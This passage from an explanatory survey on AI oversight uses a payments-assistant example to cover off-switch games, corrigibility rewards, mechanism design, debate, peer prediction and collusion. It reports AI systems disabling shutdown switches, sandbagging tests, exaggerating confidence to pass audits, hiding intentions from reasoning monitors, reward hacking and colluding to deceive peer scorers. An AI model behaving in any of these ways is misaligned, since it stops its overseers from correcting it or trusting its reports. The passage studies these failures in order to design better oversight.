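Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the invoice is genuine or forged. In the example above, asking is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is still better than switching off unless the user errs more than 43% of the time. But the more confident the assistant is that an invoice is genuine, the less human error it takes to remove the incentive to ask:

| Chance that the invoice is genuine | Value of paying at once | Value of asking a user who never errs | Error rate above which asking is no longer best |
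|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An assistant that is 99% sure would therefore bypass a user who makes one mistake in 20. If its confidence is justified, this serves the user's interests on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to nursery.

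In their own model, people err mostly when little is at stake. The machine's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and the advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *S* is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the action's value, so it measures how discerning the person is. *C* is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the loss that overruling would cause if it were unrelated to the action's value.

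A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the machine less certain than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a machine with no uncertainty about what a person wants will disable the switch if that person is not fully rational.

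The game also leaves out other ways to learn what the person wants. An assistant that can read the user's emails might disable the switch, search the emails for what the user wants, and then decide for itself. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a value-learning system will respect shutdown. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows what the person has observed. A payments assistant would often fail the second condition, for example when a supplier has told the user something by phone.

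### A wrong prior

The incentive to wait also depends on the machine's uncertainty being of the right kind. If the assistant gives no probability to an invoice being forged, it will treat the user's refusal as a mistake. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how costly such an error can be. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.)

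In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the formula for the action's value, which makes the machine value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of runs, an average of 2.5 per run. Since no run can gain more than 2, the machine does more harm than good on average.

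Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates that continuing is worth more than stopping. But if the programmers hard-code obedience to that instruction, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hard-coding also fails if the machine can avoid reaching a point where the instruction applies. Designers could reward the machine for shutting down, but a large reward would make even a correctly built machine shut down for no reason. They could instead set the reward equal to the expected reward from continuing. In Carey's examples, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward and fails if avoiding it slightly raises that reward, for instance because the machine can reuse the switch's parts.

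Carey argues more broadly that a shutdown button is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the machine's entire prior being right. Relying on one small module that engineers can verify is safer. For the payments assistant, the bank could run a short program that revokes access when the user presses a button.

### Rewarding the system for accepting correction

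A system that accepts correction and shutdown is called corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes rewarding corrigibility directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. The system is scored separately on five things, in descending order of weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights differ enough that success at the task can never make up for a failure on safety.

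A system that maximises the weighted total exactly will always wait, however often the person errs, because waiting itself earns the score with the highest weight. The payments assistant would therefore ask about every payment, but this does not ensure that the payments are good. Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can still do harm on average, and adds the assumption that the person refuses whenever the action looks worse than stopping.

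Trained systems only approximate this ideal, so Nayebi bounds the probability of failure, meaning that the system acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or does something irreversible. Let *m* be the largest difference between the learned total score and the intended one in any possible history. Let *s* be the shortfall between the system's average score and the best achievable. For a single round,

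Pr(failure) ≤ (*s* + 4*m*) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the Δs are safety margins set by the gaps between the weights. The idea is that if every lie costs at least Δ₂ and the system's average score is within some small amount of the best, the system can lie only rarely. With all three margins at 10 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 1.5%.

Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't improve this bound, because it would multiply the errors by ten too. Since Δ₁ is always less than twice the weight on waiting, a worst-case error of *η* in the learned score for waiting adds more than 2*η* to the bound. To keep the probability of failure below one in 100,000, the developer would have to show that this score is accurate to within 1/200,000 in every possible history. Ordinary tests measure average error, and nobody can verify the worst-case error of a large language model, although Nayebi describes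 the remaining work as ordinary machine learning.

The bound for several rounds is much weaker. It applies a discount factor *γ*, which multiplies the value of a reward by *γ* for each round of delay. The proof requires every safety margin to exceed the largest difference that all later rounds could make. Δ₃ is smaller than the fourth weight, and the first four weights together are more than four times the fourth. These conditions force *γ* below 1/9, which makes the system extremely short-sighted. The bound contains the sum 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term per round, so over six rounds it is more than 66,000 times as large as for one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when *γ* is close to 1, but the limit of 1/9 holds for any choice of weights.

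Nayebi separately analyzes gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if no failure occurs, the probability of near-total loss of control is at most about 61% after one round and 95% after ten.

### Unknown aims and abilities

In the off-switch game, the machine's objective is to benefit the user, although it may be wrong about what that involves. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) drop this assumption in a preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. They analyze an AI system whose aims and abilities are both unknown, using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with private information.

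They call a full description of the system its type. A type specifies the actions the system can take, how much it values each outcome, what it believes, and what it will be able to find out. The system knows its type, and the developer has only a probability distribution over types. They then interact in three steps:

1. The system makes a report. This can be any behaviour before deployment that affects how the developer treats the system, such as a test score, an interview or a record of past work.
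2. The developer's rules recommend an action for each thing the system might find out, and set a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity represents a forbidden action.
3. The system learns more about the situation and acts. Its payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus the reward.

A system can deliberately fail a test it could pass, but it can't pass one that is beyond its abilities, so it can imitate only certain other types of system. In the simplest version of this assumption, a system can imitate any type with fewer available actions and less information. This is reasonable for well-designed tests, but it fails if a system can pass by memorising the answers.

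Incentive-compatible rules must work for every type of system, and must deter lying and disobeying together as well as each on its own. For example, an assistant might pose as a weak system to get access to payments, then use its full abilities to do something forbidden.

Developers could combine tests, interviews and rewards in countless ways. The revelation principle, a classic result that Bergemann and colleagues extend to this setting, greatly simplifies the search. Any outcome achievable under some set of rules is also achievable under rules where the developer asks the system for its type, and honesty and obedience are the system's best choice. To prove this, take any set of rules and the strategy that each type would follow under them. Under the new rules, the developer asks the system for its type and then carries out that type's strategy on its behalf. If a type could gain by lying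 under the new rules, it could already have gained under the old ones by copying another type's strategy, so its original strategy was not its best. The developer still has to find rewards that make honesty the system's best choice, because the principle doesn't imply that a system will answer honestly whenever it is asked.

Sometimes no rewards can make honesty and obedience the system's best choice. Suppose an assistant can recognise forged invoices but the developer can't, so the developer can reward or penalise only payment itself. If the assistant values paying a genuine invoice at 3 and a forged one at 1, a penalty of 2 per payment makes it pay only the genuine ones. But if it values paying genuine invoices at 1 and forged ones at 3, any penalty large enough to stop the forged payments also stops the genuine ones. Bergemann and colleagues give a general test for whether suitable rewards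 exist, which covers any number of signals and types. The developer can avoid the problem by finding out which invoices were forged and setting rewards accordingly, if that is possible.

### Sandbagging to win looser limits

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of ability, can benefit a model when a low score brings looser restrictions. Several leading developers require stronger safeguards for models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues and by OpenAI, in which models underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of abilities.

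They analyse the problem with a simple model, which also fits the payments assistant. Suppose the correct payment *θ* is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, in thousands of pounds. The user's loss is the squared difference between the amount paid and *θ*. The assistant prefers to pay *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Its ability *c* is the largest payment it can arrange. If the developer sets a cap *k*, the assistant pays the smallest of *θ* + *b*, *c* and *k*.

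The cap makes a difference only when *θ* is above *k* − *b*. In those cases, the correct payment averages (1 + *k* − *b*)/2. The best cap equals this average, so *k* = 1 − *b*, or *c* if that is lower. In one of the paper's examples, bias rises with ability according to the formula *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1:

| Ability | Bias | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.140 | 0.600 |
| 0.786 | 0.214 | 0.786 |
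| 0.900 | 0.260 | 0.740 |
| 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.700 |

The ideal cap rises with ability up to about 0.79 and then falls. If the developer used these caps, the strongest assistant would gain by underperforming until its measured ability was 0.786, which would raise its cap from 0.70 to 0.79. By its own measure, its average loss would fall from 0.072 to 0.045, while the user's would rise slightly, from 0.054 to 0.056.

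To remove the temptation to underperform on the test, the cap must never fall as measured ability rises. When bias rises with ability, the best rule of this kind is a single cap for every assistant. If abilities are evenly spread up to 1, this cap is about 0.75, which is too loose for the strongest assistants and too tight for some weaker ones. Since every assistant gets the same cap whatever its score, the developer could do just as well without the test.

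If bias falls as ability rises, testing lets the developer do as well as if the assistant's type were known. With *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*, for example, the ideal cap is 0.60 for an assistant with ability 0.6 and 0.90 for one with ability 1. Strong assistants have no reason to hide their ability, and weak ones cannot fake greater ability. More generally, testing achieves this result exactly when the ideal cap never falls as ability rises. If bias first rises and then falls, the best rule gives a range of middling assistants the same cap and the strongest a looser one.

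Tests of ability also can't help if all the assistants are equally able and differ only in bias, because each can then imitate any other. If the biases are small enough, Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best policy is a single cap of 1 − √(*b̄*² + *σ*²), where *b̄* is the average bias and *σ* its standard deviation. With an average bias of 0.2, the cap is 0.80 if the developer knows the bias exactly and about 0.78 if the standard deviation is 0.1, so a developer who knows the bias more precisely can safely give the system more freedom.

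All these rules require the developer to know how bias varies with ability, and nobody knows this for real AI systems. If a developer wrongly assumed that stronger models were better aligned, the test would give the loosest limits to the most biased systems.

### Confidence reports that decide permission

A developer might let the assistant act alone only when it reports high confidence. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, show how this can make those reports inaccurate. Suppose the assistant has a true probability *p* of handling a payment correctly and reports *r*. Training often uses the Brier score, which on average penalises (*r* − *p*)², so the honest report *r* = *p* is best. But if training also rewards the assistant for getting approval, exaggerating its confidence can increase its total reward.

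Let *w* be the weight on accurate reports and *v* the value of approval. If the assistant needs to report at least *t* to get approval, it does best to exaggerate whenever

*v* > *w*(*t* − *p*)².

With a threshold of 90% and *w* equal to 25*v*, the assistant would report 90% for every payment with a true probability between 70% and 90%. Raising *w* narrows this range but never removes it, because the assistant has to exaggerate only slightly when a payment is just below the threshold. Small exaggerations are also hard to detect. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, 150 outcomes are enough to distinguish a reported 90% from a true 70% with at most a 5% chance of either kind of error, but distinguishing a reported 90% from a true 88% takes about 15,000.

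The assistant still exaggerates its confidence under a more gradual approval rule. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with reported confidence, the exaggeration is roughly proportional to the slope. Lovén and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold is the best rule for the person in charge.

The trilemma in the title of Lovén and colleagues' paper is that a system can't always choose the most useful action, report its confidence accurately and act without permission, if the most useful action sometimes has too low a chance of success to be approved. It has to give up one of these, by asking permission when unsure, exaggerating its confidence, or choosing a safer but less useful action. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and a user would usually be happy for the system to ask. More practically, the exaggeration result implies that developers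 should avoid rewarding a system for getting approval. Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, commitment and role separation, which both keep the reports accurate by giving up full autonomy.

Their definition requires each individual report to be accurate. Many audits check only that, for example, 90% of the payments with a reported confidence of 90% turn out to be correct. An assistant could pass such an audit by reporting the average for every payment. If half its payments have a 99% chance of being correct and half have an 83% chance, it could report 91% for all of them. The audit would find no error, every payment would exceed a 90% threshold, and the reports would be useless for deciding which payments to check.

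Lovén and colleagues also ran an experiment with 540 configurations, in which a selection rule picked the best of several model outputs. They report that the results supported all five of their hypotheses and were replicated on two other model families. They caution that their method of calculation exaggerates the largest effects. Selecting among outputs is also a limited test of what happens when the same incentives shape a model during training.

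### Whether incentives work on AI systems

These results assume that AI systems make consistent choices and respond to rewards. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that the usual tools for managing human agents (incentive design, monitoring and enforcement) may be ineffective for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. For example, a human bookkeeper is motivated by pay and the fear of losing the job, but nobody can be sure what would take the place of a salary for an AI payments assistant.

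One reply is that incentives can work without anyone understanding what happens inside the agent. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without knowing how bidders' brains work. In the revealed-preference tradition in economics, a preference is only a compact description of consistent choices. If an assistant's choices are consistent enough, economists can describe it as maximising some score, whatever happens in its network.

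Whether AI choices are consistent enough is an empirical question. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when dividing a budget. They also cite 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models choose more consistently between pairs of options. A larger model that chooses A over B and B over C is more likely than a smaller one to choose A over C. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it. This is a serious limitation for the payments assistant, because its prompt includes emails from strangers. An incentive that works under the user's instructions might fail after the assistant reads a fraudster's email.

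There is also evidence that rewards change behaviour, though not always as developers intend. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while still exploiting the task. In 2026, Jang and colleagues reported that models can resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the behaviour training is meant to strengthen. A reward for an action has no effect if the model never tries that action in training.

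A system may respond to incentives without planning to. If developers retrain or discard every version they catch misbehaving, the remaining versions may be those that misbehave only when nobody is checking. Bergemann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Singh and colleagues in which coding agents often gamed their tasks without writing out any plan to deceive. Incentive models could therefore predict the behaviour of systems that have nothing like human motives. The same evidence makes a system's stated reasoning a less reliable guide to which incentives affect it.

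A £750 payment cap enforced by the bank holds whatever the assistant prefers. But the choice of £750 depends on the incentive model, as does any claim that the assistant performed honestly on the test used to choose it. A developer can check part of that model by giving copies of the assistant the same test and telling only some of them that a high score will bring tighter limits. If those copies do worse, the assistant responds to this incentive, and its ordinary test scores may be too low. If the two groups score the same, that is weaker evidence that the assistant doesn't respond to the incentive, because it may have recognised the experiment.

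## Using several AI systems to keep one another honest

A developer who can't recognise a forged invoice can't reward the payments assistant for rejecting one. A second AI system might recognise the forgery, and the developer could then reward each system for exposing the other's mistakes. But the second system may be no more trustworthy than the assistant, so the reward rules have to make honesty the best choice for both.

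### Debate with a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for AI systems to keep one another honest. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a judge, usually a person, decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

The judge can't check a long argument in full, so the debaters narrow it down. Suppose the assistant claims that a year of payments to a builder was correct. The assistant splits this into two claims, one for each half of the year, and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a single payment that the judge can check. If the original claim is false, at least one half must be false, so an opponent that always finds a false half will win. If the claim is true, the assistant wins whichever half the opponent picks. Twenty such splits reduce an argument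 of a million steps to a single step.

Irving and colleagues proved that when two debaters are at equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing only its own strategy, a judge with limited computing power can correctly decide questions far too complex for it to work out alone. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and, as Nayebi points out, that the judge is correct and unbiased.

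In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the debaters must write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. The assistant would have to justify every payment in advance, including those nobody disputes.

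### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power. For example, fast tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing what divides it. A debater could claim that such a number is prime, split the possible divisors into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a divisor. Both sides know that at least one range does, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which. The opponent has to guess a range, which the debater then splits into ten smaller ones. If this happens five times, the opponent could guess correctly every time as rarely as once in 100,000 debates. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in debate experiments.

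Prover–estimator debate changes the opponent's task so that it doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks that subclaim down, and the estimator gives probabilities for the parts.
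4. If the new probabilities imply that the old one was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the error was in the other direction, the prover pays.
5. They continue to the last level, where a person judges the claim directly. The stakes rise at each level.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's error is only 0.1. If the prover uses the same trick again, the error falls to about 0.01, and the prover earns almost nothing.

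The estimator could also use low probabilities to undermine an honest argument, so the protocol works only for honest arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in their subclaims. An argument is *ρ*-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most *ε* changes the conclusion with probability at most *ρε*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority requires a quarter of the supportive studies to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps has a *ρ* of 100, because a single error in a random step affects each step only 1% of the time but always breaks the proof.

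With *d* levels of subclaims, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

Pr(the prover's answer is correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*.

The developer can make *η* as small as they like, but a smaller *η* requires more computation by the estimator. It follows that in an equilibrium where the estimator responds to the prover's strategy, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly. The limit on dishonest provers holds even without stability. If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them, which is safe but makes the protocol less useful. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong, and redefining stability fixed it.

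### Experiments with human and AI judges

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. The debaters' advantage in these tests was access to the text. Later experiments in which the judge lacked ability rather than information have given mixed results.

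In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, which could be the wrong one, left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups of judges did better, and weighted voting raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but a bank could hardly rely on one judge with 57.6% accuracy to approve payments.

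AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly explains this with tests on code and logic problems. Debate beat a single adviser in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges did much less checking once they had seen a critique, and debate had no effect. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

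### Training with debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tests whether debate improves training when the judge is weaker than the model it rewards. One Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, and a smaller Gemini model judged whether each answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

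Without a critic, the solver learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed at its peak through much more training, which matters more than the two-point gain because developers without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

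The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They expect a debater to end up exploiting the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

### Paying a system to predict another's report

Peer scoring rewards an AI system for how well its report predicts another system's report, so it doesn't need anyone who knows the answer, whereas debate needs a judge who can settle the final step.

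Suppose two AI reviewers separately examine each payment and report "fault" or "no fault". A reviewer that sees a fault assigns probability 0.8 to the other reporting one, and a reviewer that sees none assigns probability 0.3. The developer knows these probabilities and treats a report of "fault" as a forecast of 0.8 that the other reviewer will report a fault, and a report of "no fault" as a forecast of 0.3. Each reviewer's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the other's report, with "fault" counted as 1 and "no fault" as 0.

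If the other reviewer is honest, a reviewer who saw a fault can expect to lose

- 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 by reporting it
- 0.8 × 0.7² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.41 by hiding it.

A reviewer who saw no fault loses 0.21 by being honest and 0.46 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium.

But if both reviewers always report "no fault", each loses only 0.3², or 0.09. A reviewer who switched to "fault" alone would lose 0.64, so this is also an equilibrium, and its loss is lower than under honest reporting. If both always report "fault", the loss is lower still, at 0.04. Both strategies do better than honesty because the scoring rule rewards predictable reports, and reports that never change are the easiest to predict.

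Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a scoring rule that addresses this. A separate model, called the expert, predicts one reviewer's report before and after seeing the other's. The other reviewer's score is

ln Pr(report after) − ln Pr(report before),

so a report earns something only if it improves the prediction. If both reviewers see faults equally often, the figures above imply that each sees one in 60% of payments, and honest reports earn about 0.13 on average. Under silent agreement, an accurate expert already knows what the next report will be, so the reports earn nothing. Qiu and colleagues give a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium, and the best-paid one for the reviewers, if everyone has the same beliefs about how the reviewers' observations are related. They prove an approximate version for differing beliefs, which requires a large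 and representative pool of reviewers and experts.

The result depends on the expert adjusting to what the reviewers do. An expert that kept expecting honest reports would give each silent reviewer a reward of ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, which is more than four times the reward for honest reporting.

### Peer prediction on language models

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer score. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This method worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

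Peer scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answers it sees, so a misleading answer does more damage to its predictions and earns a lower score. But the method isn't reliable in every subject. Average peer scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across topics within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the less accurate models tended to score higher. A developer would need to know which of these subjects the payments reviewers' work resembles before relying on their scores.

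### Peer discipline

Bergemann and colleagues extend their single-agent framework to several systems and use peer scores to control actions as well as reports. One of their examples can be applied to two payment assistants. Half of all invoices are genuine, and these look fine to both assistants. When an invoice is forged, exactly one assistant, chosen at random, sees a warning sign. Both assistants prefer to pay every invoice, but the user wants them to pay only genuine ones.

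An assistant that sees a warning is certain that the other saw none. An assistant that sees no warning thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw none either. The rules score each report by how well the belief that goes with it predicts the other assistant's report. They also cancel whatever the assistant would gain from paying and forbid any action except the one the two reports call for. If the other assistant is honest, an assistant's expected score is 2/9 higher when it reports honestly, whether or not it saw a warning.

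With large enough rewards, this method can produce any behaviour the systems are capable of. It assumes that systems of different types always have different beliefs about the others, that the developer knows those beliefs, and that nothing limits the size of rewards. Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium. In the invoice example, if one assistant always reports a warning and the other never does, neither gains by changing, and they refuse every invoice.

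### Coupled rewards

Another scheme makes each system's reward depend on the difference between the two systems' actions. Suppose two assistants know the correct payment, but one prefers to pay £200 too little and the other £200 too much. For a £500 bill, they would pay £300 and £700. The developer doesn't know how large the biases are, but knows that they are equal and opposite.

In this case, Bergemann and colleagues' scheme reduces to a penalty on the squared gap between the payments. The developer chooses a small positive number *η*. If each assistant's own loss is the squared distance from its preferred payment, a penalty of (1/(2*η*) − 1/2) times the squared gap shrinks each error to *η* times its original size. With *η* at 0.1, the assistants pay £480 and £520.

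The general version handles unequal biases by using a different reward formula for each assistant. It still requires the biases to have opposite signs and to follow a known curve, so that each bias determines the other. If both assistants preferred to overpay by £200, they would both pay £700, and the scheme would penalise neither because there would be no gap between their payments.

### A weaker system that sets a stronger one's reward

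A developer might instead use a weaker system to control a stronger one. In the model by Bergemann and colleagues, the strong system knows the correct payment, which is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £1,000. The weak system doesn't know the correct payment but can see the strong system's bias, perhaps by reading its written reasoning. The weak system may also be biased.

The developer decides how much control to give the weak system. The weak system could approve or reject the strong system's involvement (a rejection leads to a fixed £500 payment), choose which payments to permit, or set a reward for each payment. The table gives the user's average squared loss, in thousands of pounds, when the weak system prefers to overpay by £100.

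| Weak system's control | Loss if the strong system is unbiased | Loss if it prefers to overpay by £300 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose permitted payments | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set any reward | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A weak system that can set any reward replaces the strong system's bias with its own. This helps the user if the strong system is likely enough to be biased, and hurts otherwise. With these figures, full control over rewards is best if the chance of a £300 bias is above about 12%, and simple approval is best if it is below about 9%.

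The developer can do better by limiting the weak system to a menu of rewards, each of which exactly cancels one possible bias. Each reward also includes two extreme payments, which tempt the strong system only if the weak system has chosen the wrong reward. The weak system dislikes those payments so much that its best choice is the reward that makes the strong system pay the correct amount. The developer only needs to know a limit on the weak system's bias.

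This result also assumes that the weak system identifies the bias exactly and that the strong system responds perfectly to its reward. If the weak system's bias is at most £100, the larger extreme payment must be above about £1,558. A weak system that honestly underestimated the strong system's bias by £10 would then cause this overpayment on every bill above £990, which make up 1% of all bills.

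### Collusion

Most of these results cover only what one system gains by changing its behaviour alone. Several systems might gain by changing together, as the silent reviewers do. Copies of the same model could do this without exchanging messages, because they tend to respond to a situation in the same way.

Debate is a zero-sum game, so no agreement can raise both debaters' scores. This gives some protection against collusion, but only between systems whose sole goal is a high score. Two debaters that shared another goal, such as getting a forged invoice paid, could agree to let the bad argument win.

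Peer scoring has less protection. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models containing one, two or three deceivers. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored better than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a deceptive model would have scored higher on average by switching to honesty, even in a group with three deceivers. The second result is encouraging, but the models had been told to deceive and were not looking for ways to coordinate. A system that serves as the expert might also have an incentive to favor silent agreement, since it is rewarded for accurate predictions and constant reports are easy to predict.

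### Shared training

Systems can also fail together without colluding. If two reviewers were trained on similar data, both may judge a certain kind of forgery to be genuine. Peer scoring would reward them well for this shared mistake, because it rewards them for reporting their actual judgments. Debaters that make the same mistake would never argue about it, and coupled rewards don't correct a shared bias.

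The usual reply is to use varied systems. Qiu and colleagues found much the same pattern with models from three different developers. Carro and colleagues found that when groups of similar AI judges deliberated, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In mixed groups, the reverse was true. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may fail together, as the independently written programs described earlier did.

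Systems that share training can sometimes still catch each other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, and the critic still helped. Finding an error in a finished solution is a different task from avoiding it, at least in mathematics.

### From equilibrium to training

A theorem about an equilibrium describes how systems behave once none of them can gain by changing its strategy, but training may stop well short of that point. For prover–estimator debate with *ρ* at 4 and five levels, 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) is 1/4,096. The theorem then guarantees that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if neither side could gain more than about 2.4 millionths of the largest possible reward by changing its strategy. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of about 170 billion. An estimator might need far less computation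 in practice, but nobody has shown this.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that developers can see whether training has worked, because the average reward falls below a known level if the prover often answers wrongly. This check is useful only if the estimator is close to its best response. Otherwise, a prover could earn a high reward from wrong answers because the estimator had not yet learned to resist them.

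Training can also help without reaching an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues had no proof that their solver and critic were near one, yet accuracy improved and stayed higher. It improved even when they instructed the model to misbehave, which suggests that the rewards were strong enough to override the instruction. They could measure accuracy only because the mathematics problems had known answers. To do the same for the payments assistant, the developer would need invoices whose authenticity someone had already checked.

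## Stating how strong a guarantee is

A developer might claim that the payments assistant "makes a harmful payment at most one time in 1,000". This guarantee could be strong or very weak, depending on what it covers and how the developer got the number.

### Guarantees that sound alike

The claim might be about one email, the average email or every email. Suppose users receive a million different emails, all equally often, and the assistant always mishandles 1,000 of them and never mishandles the rest. Its average failure rate is one in 1,000. A developer who tested a single email over and over would most likely see no failures. But a guarantee that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 for every email would be false, because the assistant fails every time on 1,000 of them. Only a guarantee for every email gives much protection against fraudsters, who choose which emails to send, but it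 is also the hardest kind to support.

The period of use matters too. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability depends on what counts as one event. The same system can look low-risk if the event is harm in a single interaction, and high-risk if it is harm in any interaction during a year. For example, an assistant that fails once in 100,000 payments has a 1.8% chance of failing a user who makes five payments a day for a year.

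The number in a guarantee may be a sound bound, an estimate, or a value that a program would reach only with unlimited computing. Dalrymple and colleagues accept some guarantees of this last kind, in which an estimate converges on the right answer as computation increases. Suppose a program keeps trying new prompts and would eventually find every one that makes an AI assistant fail. If there are 10^5000 possible prompts, a trillion attempts would cover almost none of them. Convergence alone doesn't limit how many failures remain undiscovered, so the developer also needs a formula for the error after a given amount of computation.

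### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Produces no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, which allows comparison between systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Uses the system's responses to design new tests that might fool it |
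| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to design tests |
| 6 | Would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but searches the most suspicious areas first |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Establishes a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

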